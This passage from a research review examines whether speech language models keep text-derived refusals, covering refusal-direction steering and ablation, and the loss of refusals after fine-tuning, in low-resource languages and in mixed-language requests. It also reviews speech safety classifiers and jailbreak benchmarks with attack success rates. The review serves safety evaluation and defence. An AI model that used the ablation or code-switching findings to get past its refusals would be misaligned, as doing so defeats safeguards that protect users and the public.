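The experiment also relies on models that write their answers. MOSS-Speech can reply in speech tokens with no text, so there is no written opener from which to calculate G. Its refusals may well carry over from the text model inside it, but checking this would require a separate test on the spoken reply.

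### Strengthening the refusals a model already has

If refusals in speech depend on a direction that text can reveal, a developer could push activations along it to make the model refuse more often. This technique, called steering, requires no retraining. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of finding the vector to add in *SARSteer*. They converted harmful questions to synthetic speech and rewrote each one as a similar harmless question. For example, "How can I make a fake bank statement?" became "How can I obtain an official bank statement?" They accompanied each recording with a written instruction asking for detailed steps.

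Two of the methods compared different spoken requests. One subtracted the average activation for harmful speech from the average for harmless speech. The other used only harmful speech and subtracted the average for requests the model answered from the average for those it refused. SARSteer instead compared activations for the same harmful recording with and without the written sentence "I cannot assist with that." It averaged the difference over 100 recordings to get the steering vector.

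The attack success rates on one set of harmful questions were very different:

| Steering vector | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 15.6% |
| Harmless speech minus harmful speech | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Refused speech minus answered speech | 90.8% | 30.7% |
| SARSteer, based on refusal text | 10.8% | 10.0% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that speech activations are unsuitable for steering. They found that activations for harmful and harmless speech stay far apart at every layer, whereas those for the written versions overlap in early layers and separate later.

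A simpler explanation for the first failure is that harmless minus harmful is the reverse of the refusal direction. Adding it makes the model process a harmful request more like a harmless one, which should produce more harmful answers. When Foo and Lee added a speech-fitted direction with the opposite sign, harmful minus harmless, the margin for harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-Omni rose by 7.24.

The second failure is harder to explain, because that vector should point towards refusal. The vector may be a poor estimate, since the team had only 100 harmful recordings to split into two groups, and the groups could differ in topic as well as in the model's response. Speech-fitted directions may also work in Qwen2.5-Omni but not in the two models Lin and colleagues used. Testing both signs and both kinds of vector on the same models would settle this.

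SARSteer's other step aims to reduce over-refusal. The refusal vector may contain components that harmless requests also have, and adding these would make the model refuse harmless requests. The method finds the ten directions along which activations for harmless speech vary most and removes them from the vector. The balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, rose from 70.2% to 80.0% on Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% on Kimi-Audio. By comparison, one of the written safety prompts the team tried raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmful questions from 62% to 90%, but also raised its refusals of the harmless versions from 22% to 64%.

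In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) fitted refusal directions only on written prompts and used them to steer models that take in images and video. With their method, Qwen3-VL refused to describe 79% of unsafe images, up from 14%, and 2% of safe ones, up from almost none.

Adding the text direction alone worked badly because image vectors pointed along it whether the image was safe or not. The researchers therefore averaged the vectors for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, and subtracted that average from each new image's vector. In one model, Molmo2, this reduced refusals of safe images from 99% to 7%.

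They didn't test audio, but speech could have the same problem if switching from text to sound itself shifts vectors along the refusal direction. A developer could try to estimate the shift from ordinary harmless recordings, which are available even for unwritten languages and wouldn't need to be transcribed.

### When spoken and written requests get the same response

Front-end training largely determines how well refusals carry over. Xiang and colleagues tested their models at intervals during training, on AdvBench in writing and in synthetic English speech. The clearest case is Llama 3.2 3B, which they adapted with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights:

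| Training steps | Harmful written requests refused | Harmful spoken requests refused | Spoken factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98% | 11% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 58% | 36% |
| 6,000 | 98% | 74% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 80% | 40% |

The text model's own refusals hardly changed. Refusals of spoken requests rose as the front end improved, as we would expect if they were inherited from the text model. The team had filtered the training dialogues for safety, so the model probably got little direct training in refusing spoken requests.

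The model also learned to refuse later than it learned to answer questions. After 4,000 steps, it answered spoken questions nearly as well as it ever would, but it still failed to refuse 42% of harmful requests. A developer who stopped training once the assistant seemed useful could release it in this state. Larger models narrowed the gap sooner. Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way, refused 86% of harmful spoken requests after 2,000 steps and 97% by the end of training.

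The same team tested four public speech models. Qwen2-Audio refused 98% of the spoken requests and 99% of the written ones, and the refusal rates of SpeechGPT and GLM-4-Voice in speech were also within six percentage points of their rates in writing. BLSP refused only 9% of the spoken requests and 8% of the written ones, so it had few refusals to carry over to speech. Testing a speech model on written requests first would be an easy way to detect this lack of refusals.

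Even a well-trained front end can distort a single word. When asked aloud what language people speak in Brittany, one of Xiang and colleagues' models answered about Britain. The team found the three stretches of speech that least matched the written question and turned their vectors to point the same way as those of the written words. The model then correctly answered Breton. A similar error in a harmful request could remove the word that makes it harmful, as a recognition error can in a transcript. But here the model would also answer the distorted request, so its answer might be of little use to the person asking.

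Similar activations for text and speech in a model's middle layers don't guarantee the same answer. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same English questions as text and as synthetic speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the two versions produced similar activations in the middle layers, but the model's preference for the correct answer could still differ in the last few layers. On one set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% with text and 59.9% with speech.

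Refusals may carry over to speech better than reasoning. Removing the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-Omni has its largest effect at layers 15 to 18, before the last six layers, where Hsu and colleagues measured the difference in answers. Recognising that an AdvBench request is harmful is also easier than following a chain of logical statements. But neither team tested this link, and a subtler harmful request might need more of the reasoning that gets worse in speech.

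Similarity between speech and text vectors is a poor substitute for counting refusals. Hsu and colleagues found only weak similarity in Qwen2-Audio, which refused nearly all spoken AdvBench requests, but broad similarity in LLaMA-Omni, which refused almost nothing in the refusal-direction study. Qwen2-Audio may have learned some refusals directly when its developers trained it further on human preferences.

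Inherited refusals can also disappear after the developer has finished the model. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three audio language models on harmless spoken questions and answers. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 4.6% to 87.1% after fine-tuning on the quarter of the data selected for being closest in meaning to harmful requests. A random quarter raised the rate only to 5.4%, but random selections of other sizes raised it to as much as 33%.

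The speech encoder stayed fixed, so the damage must have happened in the rest of the model. According to Roh and colleagues, the models still detected harmful content internally but stopped acting on it. A written safety instruction at the start of each conversation brought harmful answers back to near zero.

### Written languages that the text model barely knows

Speech can at best inherit the refusals the text model has in the relevant language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 languages and gave them to three text models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. The refusal direction itself transferred very well. Removing the English direction made the models answer harmful requests in the other languages too, and directions from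 German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. But outside English, the models often failed at the earlier step of telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that set. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested one text model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Steering with the English refusal direction cut the rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

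Removing a direction fitted on Belarusian prompts made the model answer 93% of harmful requests in English, but Bashkir and Tajik prompts didn't yield a usable direction. When Ivanova removed a direction fitted on Bashkir prompts, the model still refused 94% of harmful requests in English, and the removal had no clear effect on Tajik. A developer who wants to steer a model in a language like Bashkir or Tajik would probably have to use the direction from English and accept a partial improvement.

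These percentages may overstate the danger. Ivanova checked the machine-translated prompts through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so some may have lost their harmful meaning. An answer in poor Bashkir may also be useless. In Belarusian, the model complied with 24% of the requests, but only 16% counted as successful attacks.

Still, even if a front end converted spoken Tajik perfectly into the vectors for written Tajik, the text model would presumably answer about as many harmful requests as it does in writing. Improving the front end further wouldn't help, because the text model itself doesn't refuse those requests.

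### What an unwritten language would need

None of these experiments used an unwritten language, so what follows is inference. A text model has been trained on little or no text in such a language, so for its refusals to work, the front end has to map the speech to meanings the model learned from other languages. For example, a spoken Hokkien request about a neighbour's lock would have to produce vectors like those for the same request in English or Mandarin.

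Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Mizumoto and Fujita (2026), in *Does Translation-Enhanced Speech Encoder Pre-training Affect Speech LLMs?*, point out that encoders trained for speech recognition often keep each language in its own region of the vector space, while the text model uses a shared one. An encoder can learn to transcribe speech without learning that two sentences in different languages mean the same thing. Translation requires learning this, and adding translation to the encoder's training improved the finished speech models on a range of tasks. The paper doesn't report results on refusals.

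Methods that match speech to written words directly usually depend on transcripts. *Towards Building Speech Large Language Models for Multitask Understanding in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes one for Thai that trains the front end to bring spoken Thai close to the text model's vectors for the transcript. If written translations replaced transcripts here too, training would probably have to match whole sentences, because word order differs between languages.

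The amount of data could also be a problem. *Speech LLMs in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) reports that an audio language model needs about 200 hours of training speech to match Whisper alone at speech recognition. Nobody knows how much translated speech would be enough for refusals.

Another approach, which may be simpler, is to force the front end's output to look like text. In *Is Text All You Need?*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a front end that represents each moment of speech as a weighted average of 16 of the text model's own word vectors. It works well for English, with about 4% of words wrong on clear recordings. But the design only guarantees that the output lies among the word vectors, so with too little training in a new language, the output could still represent the wrong words.

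If training on translations worked, an unwritten language such as Hokkien could end up with better refusals than a written one such as Tajik, because Hokkien speech would be matched to English text, where refusals are strong, and Tajik speech to Tajik text, where they are weak. Developers could also match Tajik speech to English translations. The most dangerous outcome is a partly successful front end, which lets the model understand enough to give useful answers but too little to recognise harm. The Llama 3.2 3B results suggest that a model can pass through such a stage even in English.

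Bilingual speakers could test for this by recording harmful requests in both the unwritten language and English, and writing down the English version. If the model refuses the written English but not the spoken English, refusals aren't carrying over from text to speech. If it refuses both English versions but answers the request in the unwritten language, the front end is failing to map that language to the right meanings.

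The developer would have to repeat the test after every round of training. Teaching a model a new language means fine-tuning it on thousands of harmless recordings, and Roh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless recordings alone can weaken refusals in English.

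## The case for classifiers that work on speech representations

LLaMA-Omni refused so few harmful spoken requests that Foo and Lee left it out of their study of refusals. Yet its internal activations contained enough information to recognise a harmful request. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) attached a small classifier to these activations, and it flagged 99% of AdvBench requests in synthetic English speech.

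A safety filter needs only a vector that differs between harmful and harmless speech, so it can work without a transcript or a refusal. Speech encoders already produce vectors, and the classifier on top can be very small. If sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors in every language, a classifier trained on English might also work in languages for which it had no labelled examples (zero-shot transfer).

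The vector has to contain the right information, though. The vector in AudioGuard's sound branch comes from speaker recognition, so it is better for telling voices apart than for identifying words. A classifier needs a vector that represents the meaning of the sentence to catch the question about the neighbour's door.

### A classifier on a shared embedding space

In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) began by building the text part of a shared embedding space for 200 languages. Their text encoder compresses a whole sentence into one vector, and a decoder has to translate the sentence from that vector alone. One vector can hold a lot of detail. When they encoded and decoded a long sentence about a Canadian professor of medicine, every name and title survived, and the main changes were synonyms such as "warned" for "cautioned".

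The team then trained speech encoders on transcribed recordings, using the method that Omnilingual SONAR later adopted. They decoded the speech vectors into English text to check how much meaning the vectors carried. On real recordings in 36 languages, the translations averaged 25.3 on a variant of BLEU, slightly above Whisper-large-v2's 24.5. For Swahili, they scored 23.5 and Whisper's scored 7.6, so a speech vector can preserve meaning in a language that Whisper translates badly.

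Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *MuTox*, used these vectors to detect toxic speech. SONAR turns the recording into a vector v of 1,024 numbers, and a network with three layers computes the probability p that the recording is toxic:

p = σ(W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁ v)))

Here f is a simple non-linear function, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The weight matrices have 1,024 × 512, 512 × 128 and 128 entries, for a total of 589,952 weights, which is consistent with the team's figure of about 600,000. The pre-trained model inside SONAR's speech encoder has 600 million parameters, about a thousand times as many.

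The team collected 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages, all of which have a standard spelling. The clips are real recordings from public speech collections and the web, and the English and Spanish ones last between two and eight seconds. Annotators judged 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish ones toxic, meaning they contained profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, threats or bullying. These categories cover abusive speech, so the question about the neighbour's door would count as clean.

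To compare speech with transcripts, the team also transcribed the clips with Whisper-large-v2. They encoded the transcripts with SONAR's text encoder and ran the same kind of classifier on those vectors. The table gives the area under the curve on the test clips for some of the languages. "Zero-shot" means all the labelled training data was in English and Spanish.

| Language | Speech, zero-shot | Speech, trained on all languages | Transcript, trained on all languages |
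|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | – | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Greek | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Bengali | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Swahili | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mandarin | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Dutch | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Average of all languages tested | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Labelled recordings in the other 28 languages helped surprisingly little, raising the average for speech from 0.77 to 0.79, or to 0.80 without English and Spanish, which have no zero-shot score. This is probably the paper's most encouraging result for developers who have no labelled data in a language. An earlier version of the classifier, in *Seamless* (2023), lost a similar 4% when its developers used it zero-shot in 19 languages.

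The comparison with transcripts is less encouraging. Transcripts gave better results in 19 of the 30 languages and speech in nine, with two ties. Without English and Spanish, the two averages are less than 0.01 apart, and many of the differences in individual languages could be chance. The Bengali test, for example, has only 38 toxic clips. But transcripts are clearly ahead in English and Spanish. At a threshold where 40% of the flagged English clips were toxic, the classifier caught 67% of toxic clips from transcripts and only 23% from speech. A list of banned words applied to the transcripts caught 31%.

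Costa-jussà and colleagues also report that MuTox doubles the F1 of the banned-word list, from 0.19 to 0.38, but this result comes from the transcript version. They describe MuTox as on par with Detoxify, an established text classifier, in the seven languages Detoxify covers. On the test clips, Detoxify averaged 0.76, the transcript version of MuTox averaged 0.77, and the speech version averaged 0.72.

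The way the clips were chosen probably favoured classifiers that work from transcripts. To avoid labelling thousands of harmless recordings, the team chose many of the clips by running text classifiers on transcripts. For languages that Detoxify doesn't cover, they ran its English version on an English translation of the clip. Text classifiers can miss veiled threats, such as "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", an example from the team's annotation guidelines. The dataset may therefore contain too few of the clips where working from the audio would help most.

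### Using written examples to train a speech filter

Most labelled safety data is written, which is one of the main objections to classifying speech. A space shared by text and speech removes this objection, because a developer can train the classifier on vectors of written examples and then use it on speech vectors. MuTox did this on a small scale, with training data that included 21,924 written English comments, more than the number of new recordings labelled for training in either English or Spanish. The same method could train a speech filter on written lists of harmful requests, although MuTox's results cover only abuse.

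Whether this would work for requests depends on how well the space separates sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "How do I open my door?" and "How do I open my neighbour's door?" Janeiro and colleagues tested a similar kind of separation when they built Omnilingual SONAR, SONAR's successor. For each recording in 36 languages, they searched for the written English sentence with the nearest vector. The candidates included the correct translation and altered copies of it, for example with a different name or number. The original SONAR picked a wrong sentence 17.7% of the time, and the successor did so 10.1% of the time with its smaller speech encoder and 11.6% with its larger one. Without the altered copies, all three had error rates below 1%, so nearly all the mistakes involved small changes in wording.

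The newer space also covers more spoken languages. SONAR had speech encoders for 37 languages when it came out and 57 by March 2024, with a separate model for each language. Omnilingual SONAR handles 177 spoken languages with one model, which is still far fewer than the about 4,200 language varieties its text encoder covers.

Simple classifiers work better on the new vectors, at least for text. They averaged 71% accuracy on a set of multilingual tests, several of which involve identifying the topic or purpose of a request, compared with 58% on SONAR's vectors. Janeiro and colleagues also trained a language model, Spectrum, only on vectors of English text. Without any training on speech, it classified spoken sentences in many languages by topic with 89% accuracy. A speech filter would need this kind of transfer, though harmful and harmless requests on the same topic are harder to tell apart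 than topics are.

Meta has built OmniTOX, a successor to MuTox, on this embedding space. *Omnilingual MT* reports an area under the curve of 0.845 for OmniTOX across 30 languages, against 0.787 for MuTox. Changing only the embedding space produced about 90% of the improvement. A version on the new space with labelled data in only English and Spanish scored 0.793, slightly better than MuTox trained on all 30 languages. A developer with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from a better encoder than from labelling more clips. But Meta built OmniTOX for a text translation project, partly to check whether translations add abuse, so these scores may not hold for speech.

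### A classifier on the speech model's own activations

OMNIGUARD does without a separate encoder. Its classifier uses the main model's own activations, so it adds very little computation. The developer first has to find a layer where the same meaning produces similar vectors in different languages, or in speech and text. Verma and colleagues give each layer a score U:

U = (average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ)) − (average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j)

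Here eᵢ is the vector for an English sentence, lᵢ is the vector for its translation, and lⱼ is the vector for the translation of a different sentence. Cos is the cosine, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Subtracting the average for mismatched pairs corrects for layers that give nearly all sentences similar vectors. In such a layer, matching pairs might average 0.90 and mismatched pairs 0.85, so U is only 0.05. A layer with averages of 0.70 and 0.20 has a U of 0.50 and is much more useful.

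In Llama 3.3 70B, a text model, U was highest at layer 57 of 81. The team averaged each prompt's vectors at that layer and passed the result to a network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Average accuracy on four toxicity tests was 73% at layer 57, compared with 64% at layer 10 and 59% at the last layer.

The team took 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, and translated them into 52 other natural languages and 20 artificial codes such as base64. They trained the classifier on half of these 73 languages and codes. It averaged 86.22% accuracy over the 53 natural languages and 73.06% over the codes. These results are for written prompts.

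The accuracy figures mostly measure how many harmful prompts the classifier catches. Of the seven English benchmarks that the team translated, five appear to contain only harmful prompts. A rival classifier that labelled almost everything safe scored about 0% on those five and about 50% on the other two. On the two benchmarks that include harmless prompts, OMNIGUARD scored 77% and 75%, slightly below PolyGuard, a multilingual text classifier that scored 78% and 77%. OMNIGUARD's large overall lead over PolyGuard on the translated benchmarks comes from the other five, where flagging too many prompts doesn't lower the score.

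For speech, Verma and colleagues switched to LLaMA-Omni. They used 636 spoken English prompts and their transcripts to choose layer 21 of 32, where speech and text matched best. They then converted the English training prompts to speech with the Kokoro synthesiser. Accuracy averaged 93% over nine spoken tests, but Kokoro also produced much of the test speech, and all the training prompts were in English. The experiments therefore don't show that the method works on human voices or on speech in other languages.

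Most of the spoken tests also seem to lack harmless requests. The exception is Toxicity Jigsaw, a set of online comments, on which the speech version of OMNIGUARD was 82% accurate and the text version was 93% accurate. On AdvBench, which has only harmful requests, the speech version scored 99% and the text version 90%. This pattern would make sense if the speech version flags both harmful and harmless inputs more often. The two versions also use very different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of speech.

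*AEGIS* (2026) bases a defence on the fact that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Its developers trained a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful audio prompts that had already obtained unsafe answers. In the finished system, when a classifier at a middle layer detects a risk, it switches on extra trained components in later layers that steer the model towards safety. The model processes harmless requests as usual if they don't trigger the classifier, which could keep over-refusal low.

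Classifiers on activations may still learn to detect something other than harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025), which tested such classifiers on text models, argues that they fail to generalise beyond their training data. A speech classifier could have the same problem and could also learn features of one synthetic voice.

### A classifier on a recogniser's encoder

A developer who can't access the main model's activations can put a classifier on the encoder of a speech recogniser. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this with OpenAI's Whisper-small. The system converts the audio to a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each pitch, and pads it to 30 seconds. The encoder turns this into 1,500 vectors. The system averages them into one vector, from which a two-layer network estimates the probability that the request is malicious. Only this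 network, with about 130,000 weights, needed training. The paper's description of the encoder is slightly unclear because it gives 512 numbers per vector, the size for Whisper-base, whereas Whisper-small uses 768.

Whisper's usual decoder can produce a transcript at the same time, but the classifier doesn't depend on it. The team reports that, on a mid-range graphics card, classification takes 90–120 milliseconds and the whole process, including the transcript, takes 280–350 milliseconds.

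The team trained and tested the system on 6,310 English clips that voice actors recorded in a studio. On the 947 test clips, it caught 293 of 300 malicious requests and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones, for an accuracy of 99.16%. The paper gives the miss rate at the default threshold as 2.33% in one table and 2.00% in another, a difference of one clip.

This test is easier than it looks because the safe and malicious clips use very different words. The safe ones include requests to set a timer or tell a joke, and the malicious ones include demands to ignore instructions or reveal a password. A simple text classifier might do just as well on the transcripts, but Ranjan and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also define "malicious" as an attack on the voice system itself, so the clips weren't designed to cover requests for dangerous help, such as the lock question.

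Four of the seven missed clips had a lot of background noise, and two were shorter than two seconds. Averaging may explain why the short ones were missed. If the average includes the silence added to reach 30 seconds, a two-second command contributes only about 100 of the 1,500 vectors. A brief harmful instruction inside a long harmless request could be missed for the same reason.

### How much text these classifiers depend on

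None of these classifiers needs a transcript to run, but their developers used a great deal of text to build them. SONAR's speech encoders were trained on about 43,600 hours of transcribed speech, and its successor's on about 121,000 hours. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, and LLaMA-Omni contains a text language model. The labelled data often began as text too. OMNIGUARD's spoken prompts were originally written, and VoiceSHIELD's actors read lines that security researchers had written.

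An encoder might in principle learn meaning from sound alone. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this depends on training with translations. The researchers gave an encoder a spoken sentence and searched for the recording of its translation. They removed sentences containing names or loanwords, which sound alike across languages and could give the answer away, and paired English, French and German with Mandarin and Japanese. Using the final layers of Whisper's encoder, they still found the right translation far more often than chance.

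The team then compared two similar encoders, one trained only to transcribe speech and one also trained to translate it into text. The encoder with translation training matched sentences much better in its final layers, while the other did so only weakly. Earlier research cited by Shim and colleagues suggests that self-supervised encoders, which learn without text, mainly represent how speech sounds. A classifier on such an encoder could probably learn to detect the sound of an insult but would have trouble detecting a polite harmful request.

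Translations into one language may be enough, however. Whisper learned to translate only into English, but *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation* (2024) reports that Whisper's encoder also matches sentences between pairs of other languages. The match was best in the last layer and much worse in the early ones. So the training text doesn't have to be in the speaker's language, which helps with unwritten languages.

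Training on text can also remove information that only audio has. SONAR's speech encoders learn to reproduce the vector of a transcript, which rewards them for ignoring tone. MuTox's annotators could label a clip toxic for an aggressive tone or a raised voice, but much of that information may be missing from the vector the classifier receives.

Two newer projects focus on tone. *ToxicTone* (2025) labels the source of toxicity in Mandarin speech and compares SONAR's speech encoder with its text encoder on transcripts. *Beyond Content* (2026) includes a set of clips in which only the delivery is toxic. Its classifier adds three layers to wav2vec 2.0, an encoder first trained on unlabelled audio. This version of the encoder was then trained on 960 hours of transcribed English, so it isn't free of text either.

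### What a new language would need

With a shared embedding space, most of the effort goes into training the speech encoder. Duquenne and colleagues had only 84 hours of transcribed speech for Telugu and 99 for Welsh, but they trained related languages together, so both probably benefited from data in other languages. For unwritten languages, written translations could replace transcripts as training targets, which Duquenne and colleagues leave for future work. Omnilingual SONAR might need less data for a new language because its speech encoder started from a model pre-trained on 4.3 million hours of unlabelled audio in more than 1,500 languages. Once the encoder places speech in the new language near sentences with the same meaning, an existing classifier could work without new training labels, though the developer would still need labelled recordings to test it.

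OMNIGUARD requires a main model that already understands the spoken language. Verma and colleagues found that it tended to be more accurate in languages where the text model was better at recognising positive and negative sentences. The layer score, U, offers an easy way to check this for speech. Bilingual speakers could record a few hundred ordinary sentences and write English translations, and the developer could calculate U at every layer. If U is low throughout, a classifier trained on those activations is unlikely to work. The artificial codes had much lower scores than natural languages, and the classifier was also less accurate on them.

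Labels may be less of a problem. On harmful English prompts disguised as computer code, fewer than five new examples raised OMNIGUARD's accuracy from about 50% to nearly 100%. A new spoken language is a much bigger change than a new format, so it would probably take more examples.

VoiceSHIELD's developers warn that the English version won't work reliably in other languages. Adapting it would require new recordings of safe and malicious requests, and the encoder may need changing too. Shim and colleagues tested Whisper on seven languages with little data. For Javanese, which Whisper doesn't officially support, transcripts from the final encoder layer contained many Indonesian words. Using an earlier layer cut the character error rate from 41% to 36%, and an earlier layer also helped in four of the other languages. But the final layers carry the most meaning across languages, so a developer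 would have to test several layers with labelled recordings in the new language.

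## Do refusals hold when requests are spoken, in other languages or under attack?

Recent speech models refuse most harmful requests spoken plainly in English or Chinese. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same requests as text, as clean synthetic speech and as varied synthetic speech. The varied clips differ in accent, age and mood, and 30% have background noise or music. The requests cover 20 kinds of harm, including weapons, fraud and dangerous medical advice. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained any usable harmful content, even with a warning attached.

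The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused. GPT-4o-Audio doesn't accept text alone.

| Model | English text | English speech, clean | English speech, varied | Chinese text | Chinese speech, clean | Chinese speech, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
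| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0% | 97.3% | – | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 91.0% |

The largest drop in refusal rate from text to speech was 4.4 percentage points, for Gemini-3-Flash with varied Chinese speech. In English, both Gemini models refused more spoken requests than written ones.

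However, the test leaves out speech that is hard to understand. The team discarded every clip in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong, which removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones. A model's front end is probably most likely to lose the harmful word in clips like these.

The two Gemini models are the newest closed models in the studies discussed here. None of these studies tests GPT-Live-1, OpenAI's current voice model. OpenAI deprecated GPT-4o-Audio before Wang and colleagues had run their follow-up tests.

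Older models vary much more in how often they answer harmful requests. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them on 246 such requests in English. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of the written requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones. GPT-4o-Audio answered 3.3% of the spoken requests and Qwen2-Audio 7.3%, while LLaMA-Omni answered 58.9%, compared with 9.6% of the written ones.

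To find out why, Peng and colleagues plotted the last-layer activations of three models. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless speech formed a single cluster, while the written versions stayed separate. Yet Verma and colleagues could detect harmful speech from an earlier layer of LLaMA-Omni. The model may lose the distinction before the last layer, or a two-dimensional plot may fail to show it.

Peng and colleagues recommend feeding speech to the model as tokens and training it on mixed speech and text. GLM-4-Voice works this way, and they report that attacks on it succeed 18.7% of the time in text and 19.5% in speech. But elsewhere the paper gives 26.4% for speech, which would raise the average for all 12 models to 22.1%. Qwen2-Audio uses continuous vectors instead of tokens, and its rates in text and speech are just as close. Three models are too few to show which design is safer.

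Refusals to handle private data carry over to speech less reliably. Wang and colleagues gave models private data such as card numbers and passwords, and asked them to repeat, format, check or save it. Across English and Chinese, Gemini-3-Pro disclosed the data in 24% of written requests and 78% of clean spoken ones. The open models disclosed it slightly less often in speech than in text, but still more than 60% of the time. It's debatable whether reading a user's own card number back is harmful, but Gemini-3-Pro clearly applied a rule in text that it mostly failed to apply in speech.

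### Harm that depends on the voice or the setting

Some requests are harmful only because of who is speaking or what is happening around them. Wang and colleagues' examples include a child asking how to drill holes in a wall and someone with slurred speech asking for directions to drive home. The team checked that every request was harmless as text, then counted how often a model mentioned the problem and either gave a warning or refused. For comparison, they gave Gemini-3-Pro the same requests in writing, with a sentence describing the speaker or the background.

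| What the audio reveals | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro, told in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 0.0% | 0.5% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| The speaker is angry | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| The speaker's words are slurred | 2.7% | 12.6% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| A child is in the background | 0.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| The background sound is itself unsafe, such as an extremist anthem | 2.8% | 8.8% | 50.9% | 85.0% |

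Failure to recognise the voice explains only part of this. When asked directly, Qwen3-Omni correctly identified a child's voice in 90% of clips, but it took the child into account in only 0.5% of its answers. Anger poses a different problem, because Gemini-3-Pro responded poorly even when the text stated that the speaker was angry. It may not have learned to calm the speaker down before explaining how to use a sharp knife.

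Answers that were cautious but didn't mention the cue got no credit, which lowers the scores. But the team reminded every model beforehand that the voice and background sounds could matter, which ordinary users won't do. Most of the speech was synthetic, but when three adults re-recorded the scripts for four of the tests, the average results changed by at most 3.2 points.

A filter that checks only a transcript can't catch any of these cases. AudioGuard could catch the ones with a child's voice, but the operator would have to add categories for topics that are harmless for adults, such as power tools.

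### Other languages, and two languages in one sentence

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine models on 100 harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They also tested each request in all ten pairs of these languages, mixing the two within the request as bilingual speakers often do. Native speakers checked the translations and the clean synthetic recordings. A language model sorted the responses into refusals, harmful answers and deflections, which are off-topic replies that neither refuse nor help.

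The table shows attack success rates. The last column averages all 15 language conditions.

| Model | One language | English and another language | Two non-English languages | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.72% | 2.58% | 7.92% | 4.76% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.60% | 3.75% | 14.17% | 8.20% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.20% | 7.25% | 12.33% | 8.60% |
| GPT-4o | 6.80% | 7.75% | 16.83% | 11.07% |
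| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.80% | 10.75% | 15.67% | 12.07% |
| SALMONN | 24.80% | 19.50% | 10.67% | 17.73% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.60% | 24.00% | 27.83% | 25.40% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.20% | 29.75% | 33.00% | 29.20% |
| Voxtral | 46.80% | 47.75% | 49.83% | 48.27% |
| Average | 16.39% | 17.01% | 20.92% | 18.37% |

Mixing English with another language made little difference. Three of the nine models did slightly better, although Ceccatelli and colleagues write that it weakens safety in all of them. Mixing two non-English languages raised the rate in every model except SALMONN. Excluding SALMONN, the average rises from 15.3% for one language to 22.2% for two non-English ones.

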